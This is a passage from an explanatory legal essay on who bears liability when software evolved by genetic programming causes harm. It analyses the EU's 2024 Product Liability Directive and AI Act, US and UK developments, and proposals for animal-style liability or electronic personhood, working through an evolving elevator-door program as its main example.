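| Which records to keep | To be able to explain later how the program arose and what people checked | The operator of the computing system |
| Release | To examine the winner as thoroughly as the possible harm requires, and to hold it back if the evidence is too weak | Reviewers, managers and certifying authorities |
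| Instructions and warnings | To tell users about known errors and the conditions that the tests covered | The seller, and users who ignore the warnings |
| To let the program keep evolving in use | To limit its changes, test new versions, and provide a way to stop it or restore an old one | The operator, who can watch it at work and whose data shape it |

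## What does the law require of those who supply evolved software?

Under fault-based liability, a person injured by a program can try to prove that its supplier was careless. The test is what a careful supplier would have foreseen and done. If an evolved program fails in a way that no careful supplier would have anticipated, the victim gets no compensation and must pay her own medical bills, which is an example of Matthias's responsibility gap.

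Under liability for defective products, the victim has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused her injury, but not that anybody did anything wrong. The manufacturer may have to pay even if its engineers took every precaution they could think of, and it can spread the cost over all its customers through prices or insurance. Paying doesn't mean the engineers deserve blame, so a victim can get compensation in cases where Matthias found nobody to hold responsible.

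### Software as a product

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the European Union's 1985 product liability rules covered software. Their replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024), settles the question by listing software as a product. The recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, in *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Union, 2024) say this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. Source code by itself counts as information rather than a product, so printing an evolved program in a journal would not create this kind of liability. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the result.

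Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or "has a product designed", so a company can't avoid liability by pointing out that a computer wrote the code. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Contracts can't exclude this liability. Matthias thought a manufacturer might be responsible if its manual left out a danger, but under the directive a warning isn't enough to make a defective product safe, so the manufacturer can be liable even if the manual mentions the danger.

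The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals: death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. The child whom Matthias's robot pet runs into would have a claim, but the executive stranded on the 34th floor would not, because missing a meeting is a purely economic loss.

The product must also have reached the market or gone into service. A program that does damage while still evolving in a laboratory would usually fall outside the directive, and the victim would have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such proof easier, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over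 AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over reviving the rules.

### When the new rules apply

The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to products from before that date. The directive's original wording covered only products released "after 9 December", so neither set of rules would have applied to a product released on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

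Each member state has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. In early December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), and *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (Matheson, 2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

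### An injury in an elevator

Suppose a company evolves a program that controls elevator doors. The winning program passes 4,600 unseen tests without a failure, which gives 99 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 closings. But the doors in a busy building may close 1,000 times a day, so the tests don't rule out an average of almost one failure a day. Then, given an unusual combination of sensor readings, the program keeps the doors closing, and they break a passenger's wrist.

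Under fault-based law, she would have to show that a careful company would have tested this combination or built in some other protection. Under the directive, she has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But the court presumes the defect if the doors obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, and it presumes the connection if a broken wrist is the kind of injury that such a defect typically causes. The company may try to rebut both presumptions, but its test results alone probably won't be enough, because they show how careful it was and not how the doors behaved that afternoon.

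In a less obvious case, such as when the company claims that she stumbled, she will need evidence. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, such as the fitness function, the test results and the records of the run. The company may have to compile this material and present it in an understandable form. If it doesn't disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Germany's law goes further by also letting courts order disclosure from third parties (law firm A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026), which could include whoever supplied the evolutionary system. An expert can examine source code without letting the other side see it, at least at first.

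The disclosed program may turn out to be as hard to follow as Koza's spirals program. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the passenger only has to show that a defect, or its connection with her injury, is likely. Under the European Union's recitals, a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. Unreadable code therefore makes the creator's company easier to sue here, whereas Matthias treated it as a reason to excuse the creator.

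The company also isn't liable if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What its own engineers knew doesn't matter. Here, a test with the right sensor readings would have revealed the fault. If the company argued that nobody can test every combination of readings, courts would probably be reluctant to accept this, because the same is true of most software and the defence would then cover a large share of ordinary bugs.

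Countries may also restrict this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A German company that sells evolved software can therefore still use it.

### The same elevator, evolving in use

Now suppose the program keeps evolving after the sale. Every night, the computer tests variants on the day's traffic and installs the best one. After eight months, it installs a version that saves time by ignoring one of the sensors, and the doors injure someone.

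A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence for defects in software that remains within the manufacturer's control, and it counts the ability to supply updates as control. The recitals apply the same principle to machine-learning algorithms. They also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Programs that evolve in use support Matthias's argument about blame most strongly, but the directive gives their manufacturers little scope to use that argument against a claim for compensation.

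Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, also considers control decisive, because a manufacturer that still has control can correct what the product has learned. He argues that the rule on continuous learning should apply only to "generative AI", by which he means systems that keep learning from their surroundings. The label is confusing, since many generative models don't change in use, but he is distinguishing software evolved before release from software that evolves in use.

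The result is less certain if the company can no longer update the elevator. The company could argue that the dangerous version appeared after it had lost control. The passenger could answer that the elevator was defective from the start, because the company sold a program that could learn to ignore a sensor, with no fixed rule to prevent this. Her argument seems stronger given the recitals, but courts will have to decide. If the building's owner had changed the fitness function without permission and made the doors more dangerous, the owner might count as the manufacturer of the modified product.

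Lawyers also disagree about how unsafe a learning product has to be before it is defective. Izquierdo Grau describes two proposed tests. The first compares the product's risk with that of a person doing the same job. If the evolved doors injured far fewer people than a human attendant would, they could pass this test despite the broken wrist. Under the second, a product is defective if the manufacturer could have avoided the harm by choosing a reasonable alternative. The doors would fail this test, because the manufacturer could reasonably have used a fixed rule that stops them whenever any sensor detects an obstacle. The second test is close to a test of whether the company was careful, so the two kinds of liability differ less in practice than in theory.

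Time limits are another problem. A manufacturer's liability normally expires ten years after the product goes on sale or into service, so if the elevator started running in March 2027, a claim for an injury in 2038 would come too late. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and continuous learning can amount to one. But unless safety rules set another threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it creates, increases or alters a hazard and the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee it. A company that foresaw how its program would evolve might therefore be liable for a shorter time than one that didn't.

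Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed limit is poorly suited to products that learn, though he adds that ten years may be enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly. This reasoning is less convincing for elevators, which often run for decades.

### Does the AI Act cover genetic programming?

Unlike the liability rules, which apply after harm has happened, the EU's AI Act imposes duties in advance, mainly on providers of "high-risk" systems. It applies to evolved software only if the software counts as AI. *Article 3 Definitions* (European Union, 2024) defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system "may" adapt after people start to use it but does not have to, so a program that evolves only before release can also qualify.

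The Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. A program that computes x² + x + 1 is therefore excluded if an engineer typed the formula, but an identical program may count as AI if GP found the formula from data.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) may exclude some evolved software. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), they exclude systems that improve mathematical optimization or speed up well-established methods, and this can include learned shortcuts and search strategies. AlphaEvolve's formula for ranking machines in a data center might fit that description. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (ICCL), that the same guidelines accept optimizing a cost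 function as a possible objective of an AI system. Every GP run optimizes a score, so the exclusion can't sensibly apply to everything GP produces. The definition probably covers programs evolved from data to make predictions or decisions, but it is doubtful that it covers those that only speed up a known calculation.

### What high-risk systems need

High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and safety components of products that need an outside assessment, such as elevators. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also clarifies that a safety function must be part of the system's intended purpose. A program that only shortens waiting times, like the one in Matthias's elevator,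 has no safety function, unlike one that keeps doors from closing on people.

If the door program is a high-risk system, the AI Act (European Union, 2024) would require roughly the following:

| Duty | What it would involve for an evolved program |
|---|---|
| Documentation | A description of the program's general logic, what it optimizes and the main design choices, with signed and dated test reports. This would include the fitness function and the reasons for it. |
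| Logging | An automatic record of relevant events during use. If the program keeps evolving, the record should show which version was running at the time of an accident. |
| Human oversight | People who understand the system's limits and can override or stop it. They don't have to follow every statement in the code. |

These duties are less demanding than aviation certification, where developers must trace each piece of code to a requirement. Still, describing even the general logic of something like the spirals program could take considerable work. The duties also affect later lawsuits, because a court presumes a product is defective if it lacks the logging that safety law requires.

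Approval is the main difficulty for a program that evolves in use. According to *Recital 128* (European Union, 2024), changes through learning don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The elevator company could let evolution vary how long the doors stay open, say between three and eight seconds, and keep the obstacle code fixed. If evolution could rewrite the whole program every night, nobody could describe the changes beforehand, and the company might need a new assessment for each version that could affect safety. In practice, this would keep the evolution of high-risk systems within narrow limits.

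### The United States and Britain

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the app, died by suicide. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The EU makes a similar distinction between software and information.

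The ruling came at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling helps people who sue over standalone software, whereas the elevator passenger could sue over the elevator, which is plainly a product. In many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented her injury, as in the second test Izquierdo Grau describes.

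Britain may follow the EU in bringing software and AI under strict product liability. *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that the Law Commission proposed this change in October 2026. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

### Animals and electronic persons

*Robots as Animals* (Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu, 2009) suggests that the law treat robots like domesticated animals. In many legal systems, a dog's keeper is liable for a bite if they knew the dog was dangerous, while a wild animal's keeper is liable regardless. This approach would suit a program that changes in use, because its owner can watch it and restrict where it operates.

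But the comparison focuses on the keeper, and the owner of a building can't inspect or retrain an elevator program as well as its manufacturer can. If the law treated the program like a dog, the first victim might also get nothing, because nobody yet knew it was dangerous. Software also differs from dogs because a company may sell thousands of identical copies, so an accident with one is evidence about all the others. Only the manufacturer, however, is likely to hear of every accident. Treating the program like a wild animal would avoid the problem of the first victim, but that is strict liability again, and it would still fall on the keeper.

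The other proposal is to make the software itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then be liable for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. Companies could use such persons to avoid liability themselves. Somebody would also have to give the software money before it could pay anyone, and requiring the manufacturer to buy insurance would be a simpler way to compensate victims.

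It would also be hard to identify the legal person. If 10,000 elevators start with the same program and each installs a new version every night, a court would have to decide whether they are one person or 10,000, and whether last night's version owes compensation for what its predecessor did. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The 2024 directive likewise imposes liability only on human beings and existing legal persons, such as companies.
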